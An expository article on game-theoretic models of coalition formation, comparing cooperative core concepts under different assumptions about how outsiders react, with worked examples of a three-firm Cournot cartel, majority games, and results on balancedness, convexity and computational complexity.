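# Modelling coalition formation: what cooperative game theory assumes and what a non-cooperative model can avoid

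## What a model of coalition formation has to specify

Coalition formation is the process by which some participants in a shared situation form a group and decide what it will do. Firms form cartels, countries form customs unions or sign environmental treaties, and politicians form parties. Members coordinate with one another but still deal at arm's length with everyone outside the group. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers several ways to predict which groups will form and on what terms, and the predictions often disagree.

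A coalition is a group of participants, called players, who coordinate their actions. A single player counts as a coalition of one, and the grand coalition contains every player. A coalition structure divides all the players into coalitions that do not overlap. Three players can form five coalition structures, one with all three together, one with all three separate, and three with two players together and the third alone.

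Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, argues that societies often divide into opposed coalitions, leaving everyone worse off, even when the parties have the information they need and could write a contract. This contradicts an argument economists associate with Ronald Coase, that players who know the relevant facts and can sign enforceable contracts should choose the arrangement that yields the most in total and then bargain over the shares. Ray attributes the problem to the negotiation, since a player may do better by standing aside while the others cooperate. A model has to specify the details that determine whether a threat to stand aside is credible, which the Coasean argument omits.

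### Starting from groups or from individuals

A cooperative model starts with what groups can obtain and assumes that something outside the model enforces whatever a group agrees. A non-cooperative model starts with the moves open to each player, the order of those moves, and what each player knows when making them. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) describes a cooperative game as one in which players may talk and form coalitions that an umpire enforces, and a non-cooperative game as one in which each player acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with anyone.

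Nash's solution for non-cooperative games is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. A strategy is a complete plan of what a player will do in every situation that could arise in the game.

In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) says that an advantage of non-cooperative models is that they can show how specific details of the interaction affect the outcome, and a limitation is that their predictions may be highly sensitive to those details. Cooperative theorists hope for conclusions that hold whatever the details are, so they leave out who spoke first and who could refuse what. They treat coalitions as the actors, assume that a coalition can form and can reach certain payoffs, and work out what each player will end up with.

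Nash also proposed a way to connect cooperative and non-cooperative games. The modeller treats each step of the bargaining that precedes a cooperative agreement as a move in a larger non-cooperative game, then solves that game. Nash used this method to obtain values for all finite two-person cooperative games and for some games with more players. Nash recognised that the difficulty then lies in finding "a suitable, and convincing, non-cooperative model for the negotiation". Several quite different models can look suitable.

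### What a coalition can obtain

The worth of a coalition is the total payoff it can obtain for its members. A characteristic function assigns each coalition S a single worth, v(S), whatever the other players do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built cooperative game theory on this function in 1944.

A single number can describe what a coalition can achieve only under transferable utility, the assumption that the coalition's worth can be divided among its members in any way. Serrano explains this assumption using money that transfers payoff between players at a one-to-one rate. Without money or a similar medium, the modeller has to list every combination of individual payoffs that the coalition can reach. For example, a partnership whose charter requires equal shares cannot pay a reluctant partner extra to stay, even though its total may be large.

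Serrano notes the implicit assumption behind the phrase "whatever the other players do", which is that players outside a coalition cannot prevent its members from achieving the payoffs on the list. This assumption is harmless in some settings. Ray's examples include a public good that only the people in one locality enjoy, a vote in which any majority takes the prize, and traders who exchange goods they already own. The assumption fails badly for a cartel, whose earnings depend on how many rivals it faces, and for a country cutting its emissions, whose gain depends on what the rest of the world emits.

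An externality is an effect of one coalition's formation or actions on the payoffs of players outside it. Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N-person games in partition function form*, generalised the characteristic function to allow for externalities. Their partition function gives each coalition a worth that depends on how the other players are grouped. The worth of a coalition S is written v(S, π), where π is the coalition structure that contains S. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, classify externalities as positive if a coalition gains when two outside coalitions merge, and negative if it loses.

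The entries in a partition function usually come from a non-cooperative calculation. Ray fixes a coalition structure and finds a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each coalition acts as a single player. The members of a coalition choose their actions jointly and treat the other coalitions as rivals. Each coalition's equilibrium payoff becomes its entry for that structure. So a cooperative model with externalities already contains an equilibrium assumption before it addresses which coalitions will form. The equilibrium must also be unique, or at least each coalition's total payoff must be the same in every equilibrium, since otherwise an entry could have several possible values.

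### Three firms in one market

*Coalition Formation*, Ray and Vohra's (2013) survey chapter for the *Handbook of Game Theory*, illustrates this with a small market. Three identical firms make the same product at a cost of 2 per unit. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price per unit is 14 minus total output. Economists call this Cournot competition. The firms may form cartels, and a cartel chooses its output to maximise its members' joint profit.

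Suppose the firms have arranged themselves into m coalitions. Take one of them, and let it produce q while all the others together produce Q. The price is then 14 − q − Q, so each unit brings in 12 − q − Q above its cost, and the coalition's profit is

q × (12 − q − Q).

For a given Q this is largest at q = (12 − Q)/2. Every coalition faces the same problem, so in equilibrium all of them produce the same amount and Q equals (m − 1)q. Substituting gives q = 12/(m + 1). The margin of price over cost works out at 12/(m + 1) as well, and each coalition therefore earns

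144/(m + 1)².

With one, two and three coalitions in the market the formula gives 36, 16 and 9.

| Coalition structure | Output of each coalition | Price | Profit of each coalition | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 6 | 8 | 36 | 12 |
| One alone, two together | 4 | 6 | 16 | 16 for the lone firm, 8 for each member of the pair |
| All three alone | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

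The last column also depends on Ray and Vohra's requirement that the firms in a coalition share its profit equally, so three firms split 36 into 12 each and a pair splits 16 into 8 each. Under transferable utility, the coalition totals would be the same, but the members could divide them differently.

The number of firms in a coalition does not appear in the formula. Two firms that merge their decisions have the same unit cost as one, so they compete as one firm and split one firm's profit, which makes merging unattractive. When two of three separate firms join, they cut their combined output from 6 to 4 to raise the price, and the third firm responds by expanding from 3 to 4. Profit falls from 9 to 8 for each firm in the pair and rises from 9 to 16 for the third firm, so the merger has a large positive externality.

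Joint profit is highest, at 36, when all three collude. It is 32 when two of them pair up and 27 when they all stand alone. (These are the firms' gains. Customers pay 8 under the full cartel and 5 under full competition, and nobody in this model counts them as players.)

### The core

Given each coalition's worth, a cooperative theorist needs a test of which agreements are stable. The usual test is whether any coalition can block the outcome, which it can do if it can leave and make all its members better off. The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can block.

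For three players with transferable utility, write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the payoffs that a proposed agreement gives them. The agreement is in the core if it divides exactly what the grand coalition can obtain,

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = v({1,2,3}),

if no pair could obtain more than its two members receive,

x₁ + x₂ ≥ v({1,2}), x₁ + x₃ ≥ v({1,3}), x₂ + x₃ ≥ v({2,3}),

and if no player could obtain more alone,

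x₁ ≥ v({1}), x₂ ≥ v({2}), x₃ ≥ v({3}).

With more players, there is still one equation for the grand coalition and one inequality for every smaller coalition. A coalition S blocks when v(S) exceeds the sum of what its members would get.

Now suppose three players, rather than the firms, can obtain 2 each alone, 6 as any pair, and 12 all together. An agreement that pays 8, 2 and 2 satisfies the equation and all three individual inequalities, but players 2 and 3 receive only 4 between them when they could have 6, so they would leave and take 3 each. An agreement that pays 4 to everyone is in the core, because every pair then receives 8 and every individual 4.

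The same calculation cannot be completed for the three firms. The grand coalition is worth 36 and a pair is worth 16, but the inequality for firm 1 requires a single value for v({1}), and the table gives 16 if the other two firms stay together and 9 if they separate. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude more generally that the core is not uniquely defined when there are externalities, because it depends on how a departing coalition expects the remaining players to react. The modeller has to specify that expectation.

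### Forming a coalition and enforcing its agreement

Firms may never agree to form a cartel, or they may form one and then cheat. Ray and Vohra call these the problems of formation and enforcement, and the literature treats them separately. Their chapter deals only with formation, and they assume that an agreement, once made, holds.

The market above shows why the two are easy to confuse. Under the full cartel each firm produces 2. Suppose one firm signs the agreement but secretly produces the output that maximizes its own profit, while the other two keep to their quotas. Their combined output is 4, so the cheat's best reply is (12 − 4)/2 = 4. The price falls to 6, and the cheat earns 16 while the other two earn 8 each. The table shows the same profits for a firm that openly stays out and faces a cartel of the other two, because a two-firm cartel with one rival also happens to produce 4 in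 total.

The two situations differ even though the numbers are the same. A firm that cheats exploits quotas that the others have already fixed, and the remedies are an inspector, a court, or retaliation in next year's market. A firm that stays out has broken no agreement. The other two know it is out and can reconsider everything, including whether to remain a pair. If they separate, the firm outside earns 9, which is less than the 12 it turned down. Analysing enforcement therefore means looking for a profitable breach while holding the others' actions fixed, whereas analysing formation requires working out what the others will do next.

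Without enforcement, the cartel cannot hold if the market opens only once. Each firm's best reply to a combined output of 6 from the other two is 3, and three firms producing 3 each is the only Nash equilibrium, whatever they promised one another beforehand. Repeated dealings can change this, but Ray sets aside the large literature on how they do so. An agreement may hold because courts uphold it, because of social sanctions, or because the parties will meet again, and the reason matters little for studying how coalitions form. Ray admits that agreements are not always binding and that people are not always fully informed, but defends these assumptions on the grounds that many situations come close enough to them, and that negotiation can end badly even under assumptions this favourable.

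This separation also clears up an ambiguity in the word "non-cooperative". Nash defined a non-cooperative game as one with no umpire. In the literature on coalition formation, the word more often describes only the negotiation, in which individual players make, accept and reject proposals in their own interest before the umpire enforces the contract they sign. *Negotiated Binding Agreements* (Gavan, 2025) presents a recent model of this type. In each round, every player proposes an action for themselves. Once they all repeat their proposals from the previous round, the agreement becomes binding. The players are fully informed and in no hurry, yet they can settle on an inefficient agreement, because nobody has a reason to propose or confirm a better one if they expect the others not to confirm it.

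Ray and Vohra divide theories of coalition formation into a blocking approach, which descends from the core and has whole coalitions raising objections, and a bargaining approach, in which individuals make proposals. A modeller who moves from blocking to bargaining no longer treats the coalition as a unit of decision, but must specify the bargaining rules. Both approaches assume that agreements are binding, so the move does not explain why anyone keeps them.

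### The choices a modeller must make

Whichever approach one takes, the three-firm market cannot yield a prediction until somebody has settled five matters.

1. Who the players are. Adding a fourth identical firm cuts an equal share of the full cartel's profit from 12 to 9, while a lone firm facing a single cartel of all the others still earns 16.

2. Who may deviate together. One can allow only individuals to depart, or groups of any size, as in strong Nash equilibrium. There are restrictions in between. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, picture all the players in one negotiation room, from which any group may walk out into a room of its own; groups can split further after that, but nobody may join up with players in another room.

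3. How the outsiders react. For a firm that leaves the full cartel, this is the difference between 16 and 9.

4. Whether the deviation would last. Members of the departing group may desert it in their turn, and the players left behind may regroup. In the market, each member of the abandoned pair earns 8 and would earn 9 by breaking away, so a firm that counts on 16 is counting on two others to forgo a gain.

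5. What is binding, and for how long. Ray's illustration is pollution control. A country that builds dirty factories from scratch has committed itself to staying out of a clean-air agreement, because rebuilding would cost too much. If it can bolt filters onto the existing plant at moderate cost, the others can still pay it to come back in.

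## Deciding how outsiders react when a coalition leaves

Computing the core of the three-firm market requires an assumption about what the remaining firms do when some firms leave. This is the model's reaction assumption.

Ray observes that the outsiders' reaction matters only when there are externalities, since otherwise a coalition that leaves has no reason to care how they regroup. With externalities, the modeller has to assume some reaction, and four assumptions have become standard. Under alpha and beta, the outsiders do as much damage as they can. Under gamma they split into single players, and under delta they stay together.

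### Outsiders do their worst

Von Neumann and Morgenstern built the characteristic function on pessimism. A coalition S counts only on what it can secure when everyone outside it acts together to hold its payoff down. Let a be a joint plan of action for S, b a joint plan for the outsiders, and U(a, b) the total payoff that S then receives. The alpha worth of S is

vα(S) = max over a of [ min over b of U(a, b) ].

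In this calculation S moves first. The outsiders see its plan and choose the most damaging reply, and S, expecting this, picks the plan whose worst case is the least bad. The beta worth reverses the order:

vβ(S) = min over b of [ max over a of U(a, b) ].

In the definition of vβ(S), the outsiders commit to a strategy first and S then chooses its best response. Moving second is never a disadvantage for S when the outsiders are trying to minimise its payoff, so vβ(S) is at least as large as vα(S).

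Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, distinguished alpha-effectiveness from beta-effectiveness for games in which coalition members cannot transfer payoff to one another. In these games, a coalition must secure an amount for each member, not just a total. A coalition is alpha-effective for a list of payoffs if it has a single joint plan that gives every member at least the listed amount whatever the outsiders do. It is beta-effective if, for each plan of the outsiders, it has some reply that gives every member at least that amount.

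Aumann's example pits players 1 and 2, acting as a coalition, against player 3. Each side picks left or right. If both sides pick left, player 1 gains 1 and player 2 loses 1. If both pick right, player 1 loses 1 and player 2 gains 1. If the sides pick differently, players 1 and 2 get 0 each. When the pair moves second, it can secure 0 for both members by picking the opposite of player 3's choice. If player 3 randomizes, picking left with probability q, the pair can pick left with probability 1 − q, so that each member's expected gains and losses cancel. When the pair moves first, player 3 can respond to any odds it chooses by picking the option that leaves one of the two with an expected loss.

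The pair's total payoff is 0 in every cell of this game, so alpha and beta would coincide if player 1 could compensate player 2. Okada notes in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in General n-Person Cooperative Games* that they coincide in all two-player games and in all games with transferable utility. With transferable utility, S and the outsiders contest only S's total payoff, and von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the order of moves doesn't affect that total when both sides can randomise.

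In the three-firm market, both worths are 0, whether one firm leaves or two. The price exceeds the unit cost of 2 only while total output is below 12, and the model allows the outsiders, even a single firm, to produce 12 themselves. If the departing firms have already fixed a positive output, they then sell at a loss. If they choose their output after seeing what the outsiders produce, their best choice is to produce nothing.

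### Outsiders split up, or stay together

In *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, Hart and Kurz (1983) used versions of alpha and beta and added gamma and delta, which come from a game in which each player names the coalition they want to join. Under gamma, a coalition forms only if all its members name it, so if one member leaves, the rest are left on their own. Under delta, players who name the same coalition stay together even if some of the others they named go elsewhere.

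Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, restates these rules in terms of who ends up with whom. Suppose eight players are in three coalitions, {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8}, and players 3 and 4 leave to form a pair. Under gamma, their former partners are each left alone, which gives {1}, {2}, {3,4}, {5}, {6}, {7,8}. Under delta, the remaining members of each coalition stay together, which gives {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8}. Players 7 and 8 remain a pair under both rules because nobody left their coalition.

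A test of the core starts from the grand coalition, where every outsider has just lost a partner. The two rules then reduce to entries in the partition function:

vγ(S) = v(S, π), where π contains S and each outsider alone;

vδ(S) = v(S, π), where π contains S and one coalition of all the outsiders.

Hart and Kurz's versions of alpha and beta are milder than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. In Hart and Kurz's versions, outsiders choose only how to group themselves, and payoffs follow from the grouping, so outsiders cannot flood the market. Two abandoned firms do the most damage to the firm that left by separating, which leaves it with 9, the same as under gamma. Abe proves that alpha and beta agree in this setting if outsiders always do the most damage by splitting up, or always by merging. Because "alpha" can refer to either version, one has to check whether the modeller lets outsiders choose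 their actions or only their partners. The calculations that follow use the original version, in which they choose actions.

### The core of the three-firm market under each assumption

Suppose the firms can divide the full cartel's 36 in any way they like.

Under alpha or beta, any smaller coalition is worth 0, so every division of 36 that gives no firm a negative amount is in the core, including one that gives a single firm everything.

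Under gamma, a lone firm is worth 9 because the other two separate, and a pair is worth 16 because the one firm left outside has nobody to separate from. Each firm must therefore receive at least 9. Any two firms then receive at least 18, which exceeds 16, so the condition for pairs adds no further restriction. One firm can take at most 18. An agreement of 20, 8 and 8 passes the alpha test but fails under gamma, since either firm receiving 8 would leave for 9.

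Under the delta assumption, a lone firm is worth 16 because it faces a single cartel of the other two. The core is empty because giving each of the three firms at least 16 would take 48, and only 36 is available.

| Reaction assumed | Worth of a lone firm | Worth of a pair | Divisions of 36 in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders do their worst (alpha, beta) | 0 | 0 | All with no negative share |
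| Outsiders split up (gamma) | 9 | 16 | All giving each firm at least 9 |
| Outsiders stay together (delta) | 16 | 16 | None |

The costs, demand and firms are the same in every row, yet a modeller could choose a row to show that cartels are stable or one to show that they are not.

The sign of the externality determines whether the gamma core or the delta core is smaller. *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* (Chander, 2015) shows that the delta core lies inside the gamma core when externalities are positive. A departing coalition then gains if the outsiders merge, so it expects a higher payoff under the delta assumption and objects to more agreements. With negative externalities, the gamma core lies inside the delta core.

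Suppose three players get 18 together and any pair gets 11, while a player alone gets 5 if the other two are separate and 1 if they are together. The division 7, 7, 4 is stable under delta because the other two would stay together if the third player left, leaving that player with 1, and every pair already has at least 11. Under gamma, the other two would separate, so the third player would get 5 by leaving and therefore blocks the division.

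### What a flood would cost

The alpha core contains agreements that give a firm nothing, which the firm accepts because it fears what its rivals would do if it left. Suppose it leaves anyway and produces 4, its equilibrium output against a single rival. The remaining pair can earn 16 by also producing 4. To hold the leaver's profit to 0, the pair must produce 8, which lowers the price to 2 and leaves the pair with 0 instead of 16.

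Flooding the market in advance is no safer. If the pair commits to selling 12 units and the leaver sells one, the price falls to 1, which is 1 below the cost of each unit, so the leaver loses 1 and the pair loses 12.

In *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, Ray and Vohra call this supposed behaviour "bloodthirsty" and see no reason for a departing coalition to expect it. They use a market of two firms, where nobody has to guess how outsiders will group themselves. With the costs and demand used above, two firms could share 36 as a cartel and would earn 16 each as rivals. A division of 35 and 1 is in the alpha core, yet the firm offered 1 can get 16 by breaking off the talks.

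Ray rejects the defence of pessimism as the cautious choice for a modeller. A coalition that fears the worst objects less often, so other coalitions can more easily carry out plans it would otherwise have opposed. The effect of pessimism therefore alternates between restrictive and permissive along a chain of objections and counterobjections.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised that outsiders would naturally want to raise their own payoff, which in a general game need not mean lowering anyone else's. Ray recounts how they nevertheless defended assuming that outsiders would try to hurt the coalition. They argued that inflicting losses, or threatening to, can pressure an opponent into paying compensation or changing its plans. They conceded that this was not a full justification, which would have to come from "success in examples". Ray replies that the argument requires a game in which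 threats and responses play out over time, which is different from the one being analysed.

Aumann studied infinitely repeated games in which players care about their long-run average payoff. In these games, the beta core consists of exactly the payoffs that strong Nash equilibria can produce. A strong Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no group can gain by changing together while everyone else's strategies stay fixed. This result gives the beta core a sounder basis than pressure in a single encounter, and Aumann suggested that it might prove the more significant of the two concepts. But the equilibrium test assumes that the punishers keep to their strategies, so it does not show whether two firms facing a real defector would go through with a flood that costs them 16 a round.

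Their other defence was that any game has a constant total once side payments are possible. Ray objects that a coalition that has left is no longer party to an agreement with the rest, so there can be no binding payments between them.

### Where the worst case does no harm

The worst-case assumption is correct when the outsiders gain whatever S loses, as in a zero-sum game or any other game with a fixed total, because they then hurt S by helping themselves. If three people divide 100 by majority vote, two of them can take all of it out of self-interest alone and leave the third with nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern spend more than 400 of their book's 740 pages on zero-sum games, and Ray suggests that by the time they reached general games they were too attached to the characteristic function to give it up.

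The assumption about how outsiders react is also harmless when they cannot affect the coalition, as with traders who exchange only goods they already own. The coalition is then equally well off whatever the outsiders do, so the alpha, beta, gamma and delta assumptions all give the same worth and the same core.

A modeller can test whether the assumption about outsiders' reactions matters by fixing a coalition and varying what the outsiders do. The assumption can be left alone if the coalition's payoff stays the same, or if every change in it is matched by an equal and opposite change in the outsiders' payoff. The three-firm market meets neither condition, because a lone firm's profit ranges from 0 to 16, and when the other two firms flood the market to push it to 0, they lose profit too.

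### Predicting the reaction

Ray and Vohra's alternative is to make the reaction a result of the theory. A departing coalition should neither take the outsiders' conduct as given nor fear the worst, but work out the equilibrium that its own departure would bring about. In their handbook chapter, Ray and Vohra call this the prediction problem. Gamma and delta leave it unsolved, because they fix the outsiders' grouping in advance without asking whether it suits them. (Whether the departing group would itself hold together belongs to the theory of farsighted stability.)

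If one of the three firms leaves, the other two each gain by separating, so the firm that leaves gets 9, and gamma happens to give the right answer.

Ray and Vohra's *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (1999) contrasts this market with a case that has the opposite outcome. Three people can provide a public good that is worth 1 to each of them if all three cooperate. If one withdraws and the other two continue, the one who left gets 2 without contributing and the others get 0.25 each. If the other two also stop, everyone gets 0. The remaining pair will therefore stay together, and anyone who leaves can expect 2. Full cooperation yields only 3 in total, so no division of it can give all three people the 2 they could each get by leaving. A modeller who assumed gamma would have set the leaver's payoff at 0 and concluded that equal sharing was stable.

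Ray and Vohra simply posit those payoffs, but Ray's book has a public-good model from which a similar pattern follows. Each person contributes an amount r at a personal cost of r³/3, and every unit contributed gives one unit of benefit to all three people. A coalition of s members chooses the contribution per member that maximises

s × r − r³/3,

which gives r = √s. If the outsiders contribute z in total, each member's payoff is

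z + (2/3) × s^(3/2).

If all three players stay together, each gets an equal share of 3.46. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the leaver gets 3.50 and the others get 2.89 each. If all three act alone, each gets 2.67. The remaining pair therefore has no reason to split, and the leaver gains slightly by leaving. Keeping all three in the grand coalition would require giving each player at least 3.50, or 10.49 in total, but only 10.39 is available, so the core is narrowly empty under the predicted reaction. Under gamma, equal sharing would be comfortably inside the core.

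Ray and Vohra's 1999 model treats departures as final, and its prediction about the outsiders depends on that assumption. If renegotiation were possible, the abandoned pair should try to lure the leaver back, because cooperation among all three still produces the largest total. Ray and Vohra accept that the outcome should be efficient if every agreement is open to renegotiation. But they doubt that the leaver's bargaining advantage is credible unless the leaver actually leaves, and they think the advantage could pass to someone else once the leaver returned.

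Huang and Sjöström and, separately, Kóczy built a prediction of how outsiders react into the definition of the core. In their recursive core, which Okada describes, a coalition that leaves expects the outsiders to reach an outcome in the core of the smaller game that remains among them, and the same rule applies to anyone who leaves that smaller game. In the three-firm market, the two abandoned firms would share 16 if they stayed together but could earn 9 each apart, so no division keeps them together. The firm that leaves therefore expects 9, and the recursive core is the set of divisions that give each firm at least 9. In Ray's public-good model, the same rule keeps the abandoned pair together and leaves the core empty.

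However, the smaller game may have several core outcomes, with different consequences for the coalition that left. Kóczy therefore defines a pessimistic version and an optimistic one. The modeller must again choose whether the coalition expects the worst or the best, but the worst is now limited to outcomes the outsiders could themselves settle on.

In Okada's own proposal, the Nash core, the outsiders respond by bargaining among themselves according to a standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution. The proposal also changes the timing, because a coalition that forms commits to an action before the others negotiate. This reverses the prediction for the three firms. If the leaver commits to an output of 6, the other two earn 4.5 each by cooperating and producing 3 in total, but only 4 each by competing and producing 2 each, so they stay together. The price is then 5 and the leaver earns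 18.

In the earlier calculation, the abandoned firms gained by separating because the leaver responded by cutting its output from 4 to 3. If the leaver's output is already fixed, it cannot respond this way, so the others gain nothing by separating. Each firm can then expect 18 from leaving first, and no division of 36 can give all three that much.

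## Checking whether any agreement survives, and what the number of players changes

Once the modeller has chosen a reaction assumption, every coalition has a single worth, so the modeller can calculate whether any agreement survives. A small voting game illustrates the test.

### The majority game

Three players divide 1 unit of money by majority vote. Any two of them, or all three together, can take all of it, and a player alone gets nothing.

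Suppose they agree on a third each. Players 1 and 2 can drop player 3 and take a half each. Player 3 can then offer player 1 a share of 0.6 and keep 0.4, which leaves player 2 looking for a partner. An agreement in the core would have to satisfy every pair at once:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Each player's share appears in two of these inequalities, so adding all three gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3. The shares would have to total at least 1.5, but the players have only 1 to divide, so the core is empty. Serrano interprets an empty core as strong instability, because whatever the proposal, some coalition can upset it. The players may still agree, and models with explicit bargaining rules predict divisions for this game.

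### Balanced weights

The same addition works for any game, with a weight λ(S) of zero or more on each coalition S. The weights are balanced if, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Manea (2017), in the lecture notes *Cooperative Games*, explains them as shares of time. Each player has one unit of time to divide among coalitions, and a coalition S produces λ(S) × v(S) if all its members meet for a fraction λ(S) of the time. In the majority game, each pair can meet for half the time, which uses all of every player's time and produces ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5.

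Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 independently proved that a game with transferable utility has a non-empty core if and only if, for every set of balanced weights,

sum over all S of λ(S) × v(S) ≤ v(N),

where N is the grand coalition. In other words, the core is empty exactly when some part-time arrangement would produce more than everyone working together full time.

For one direction of the proof, suppose an agreement is in the core. Each coalition's members then receive at least its worth, so the weighted sum of the worths is at most the weighted sum of what the members receive. Each player's weights add up to 1, so the second sum counts every payoff once and equals v(N). The other direction uses linear programming, the mathematics of finding the largest or smallest value of a sum subject to linear inequalities. Its duality theorem implies that the smallest total that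 would give every coalition at least its worth equals the most that part-time coalitions could produce. If that amount is no more than v(N), the grand coalition can divide v(N) in a way that no coalition blocks.

There are infinitely many balanced weights, but the modeller needs to check only the minimal balanced collections, those from which no coalition can be dropped without losing the balance. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2023), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, count six for three players. One is the grand coalition by itself, which imposes no condition. The other five require that

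v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}) ≤ v(N),

v({1,2}) + v({3}) ≤ v(N), and likewise for the other two pairs,

½ × [v({1,2}) + v({1,3}) + v({2,3})] ≤ v(N).

These conditions reproduce the earlier results for the three-firm market. Under gamma the left-hand sides are 27, 25 and 24, all below 36. Under delta they are 48, 32 and 24, so only the condition on single firms fails. The total of 48 is more than the market could yield because it treats each firm as the lone outsider facing a cartel of two, and all three cannot be in that position at once.

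The weights need not be equal. Suppose one party in a parliament has two seats, three parties have one seat each, and any three of the five seats win a prize of 1. The large party can win with any small one, and the three small parties can win together. Weights of ⅓ on each pair containing the large party and ⅔ on the trio of small parties are balanced. The weighted sum of the prizes is 5/3, which exceeds the available prize of 1, so this core is empty too.

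The test can be very sensitive to the numbers. *Cooperative games and multiagent systems* (Airiau, 2013) gives an example from Kahan and Rapoport in which players A and B can obtain 90 together, A and C 80, B and C 70, and all three 120. Weighting each pair by one half gives exactly 120, and the core contains a single agreement, which pays A 50, B 40 and C 30. If all three could obtain only 119 together, the core would be empty.

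Without transferable utility, the test can show that the core is non-empty but not that it is empty. Serrano cites Herbert Scarf's 1967 theorem that the core is non-empty if the grand coalition can carry out every time-sharing arrangement its members might devise.

### Superadditivity and convexity

Two simpler properties can sometimes replace the full test. A game is superadditive if any two coalitions with no member in common can obtain at least as much together as apart:

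v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, justify superadditivity in the usual way, by noting that a merged coalition can always choose not to coordinate. Superadditivity guarantees that no coalition structure produces more in total than the grand coalition, but not that the core is nonempty. The majority game, for example, is superadditive and has an empty core.

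The three-firm market under gamma has a non-empty core even though it is not superadditive. The usual justification for superadditivity fails because the third firm expands when the other two merge, so the merged pair earns less than its members earned apart.

Convexity is stronger. A game is convex if, for any two coalitions, including those that overlap,

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

In a convex game, a player adds at least as much by joining a larger coalition as by joining a smaller one contained in it. The majority game is not convex, because player 3 adds 1 by joining player 1 alone and nothing by joining players 1 and 2 together.

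Every convex game has a non-empty core, and Manea's proof constructs an agreement in it. The players line up in any order, and each receives what they add to the worth of the players ahead of them. By convexity, each member of a coalition adds at least as much to everyone ahead of them as to only the coalition members ahead, so the coalition's members together receive at least its worth. In the earlier example, where a player alone obtains 2, a pair 6 and all three 12, the players receive 2, 4 and 6 in the order they line up.

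Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, found that in a convex game the Shapley value, which pays each player their average contribution over all orders, lies at the centre of gravity of the core's corners. In the example, it pays each player 4. He also found that the core is the game's only stable set, the solution von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed. In a stable set, no coalition can use one division to upset another, but any division outside the set can be upset by some coalition using one inside it. So in a convex game, whenever an agreement lies outside the core, some coalition can replace it with a core agreement that its members prefer.

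A game does not have to be convex to have a core. Kahan and Rapoport's game has a core but is not convex, because v({A,B}) + v({B,C}) is 160 and the grand coalition is worth only 120.

### What the theory assumes about the players

All these tests assume a fixed, finite set of players. As Airiau notes, they also assume that the characteristic function is common knowledge, so every player knows the worth of every coalition and knows that the others know it.

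Changing the list of players can change the prediction completely, so a modeller who overlooks one potential player may misjudge the division entirely. Suppose one seller has an item that is worth nothing to the seller and 1 to the only buyer. Every price between 0 and 1 is in the core. If a second identical buyer arrives, only a price of 1 is in the core, because if either buyer kept a gain, the other would outbid them. If a second identical seller then arrives, every price between 0 and 1 is in the core again, provided both sales take place at the same price.

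Airiau surveys applications in which software agents form coalitions to carry out tasks. The agents can enter or leave at any time, and they may be unsure what a coalition is worth or how competent their partners are. According to Airiau, game theory has few answers to these problems.

Even with a settled list, the number of worths grows quickly with the number of players. Each player is either in a coalition or out of it, so n players can form 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions. The number of coalition structures grows even faster, and with externalities the modeller needs a worth for every coalition in every structure.

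| Players | Coalitions | Coalition structures | Entries in a partition function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 562,595 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 52 trillion | about 423 trillion |

Modellers derive a million worths from a formula or assume that players are alike, rather than measuring each worth separately. In the market with identical firms, a coalition's profit depends only on the number of coalitions, so twenty firms require twenty numbers.

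### How hard the core is to compute

If the modeller knows the worth of every coalition, linear programming can determine whether the core is empty in a time that grows moderately with the number of coalitions. But that number grows exponentially with the number of players. With twenty players, the program has twenty unknowns and about a million inequalities.

The alternative is to store the balance conditions. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues generated all the minimal balanced collections for up to seven players. There are 42 for four players, 1,292 for five, 200,214 for six and 132,422,036 for seven. Generating the seven-player set took 63 hours. The collections depend only on the number of players, so the same list can be used for every game with that many players. With the six-player list already stored, checking 5,000 games took 0.96 seconds, compared with 24.85 seconds by linear programming.

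Conitzer and Sandholm studied a shorter description of the game that lists only coalitions whose members gain something new by combining. The modeller calculates the value of any other coalition by splitting it into listed ones in the most valuable way. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether the core is non-empty is then NP-complete. Someone with the right evidence can check a "yes" quickly, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding the answer. Such a method would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

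Their proof builds a majority game from a known puzzle. Suppose 3m workers can form only certain teams of three, each worth 3. The puzzle is whether m of these teams can include every worker exactly once. Add two players, x and y, and let three coalitions be worth 6m each: all the workers with x, all the workers with y, and x with y. Weights of one half on these three coalitions give 9m. The grand coalition reaches 9m only if the workers can divide perfectly into teams, so deciding whether the core is empty also solves the puzzle.

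In this construction, the hard part of Conitzer and Sandholm's problem is working out what the grand coalition can achieve. The problem becomes easy once the modeller supplies that number.

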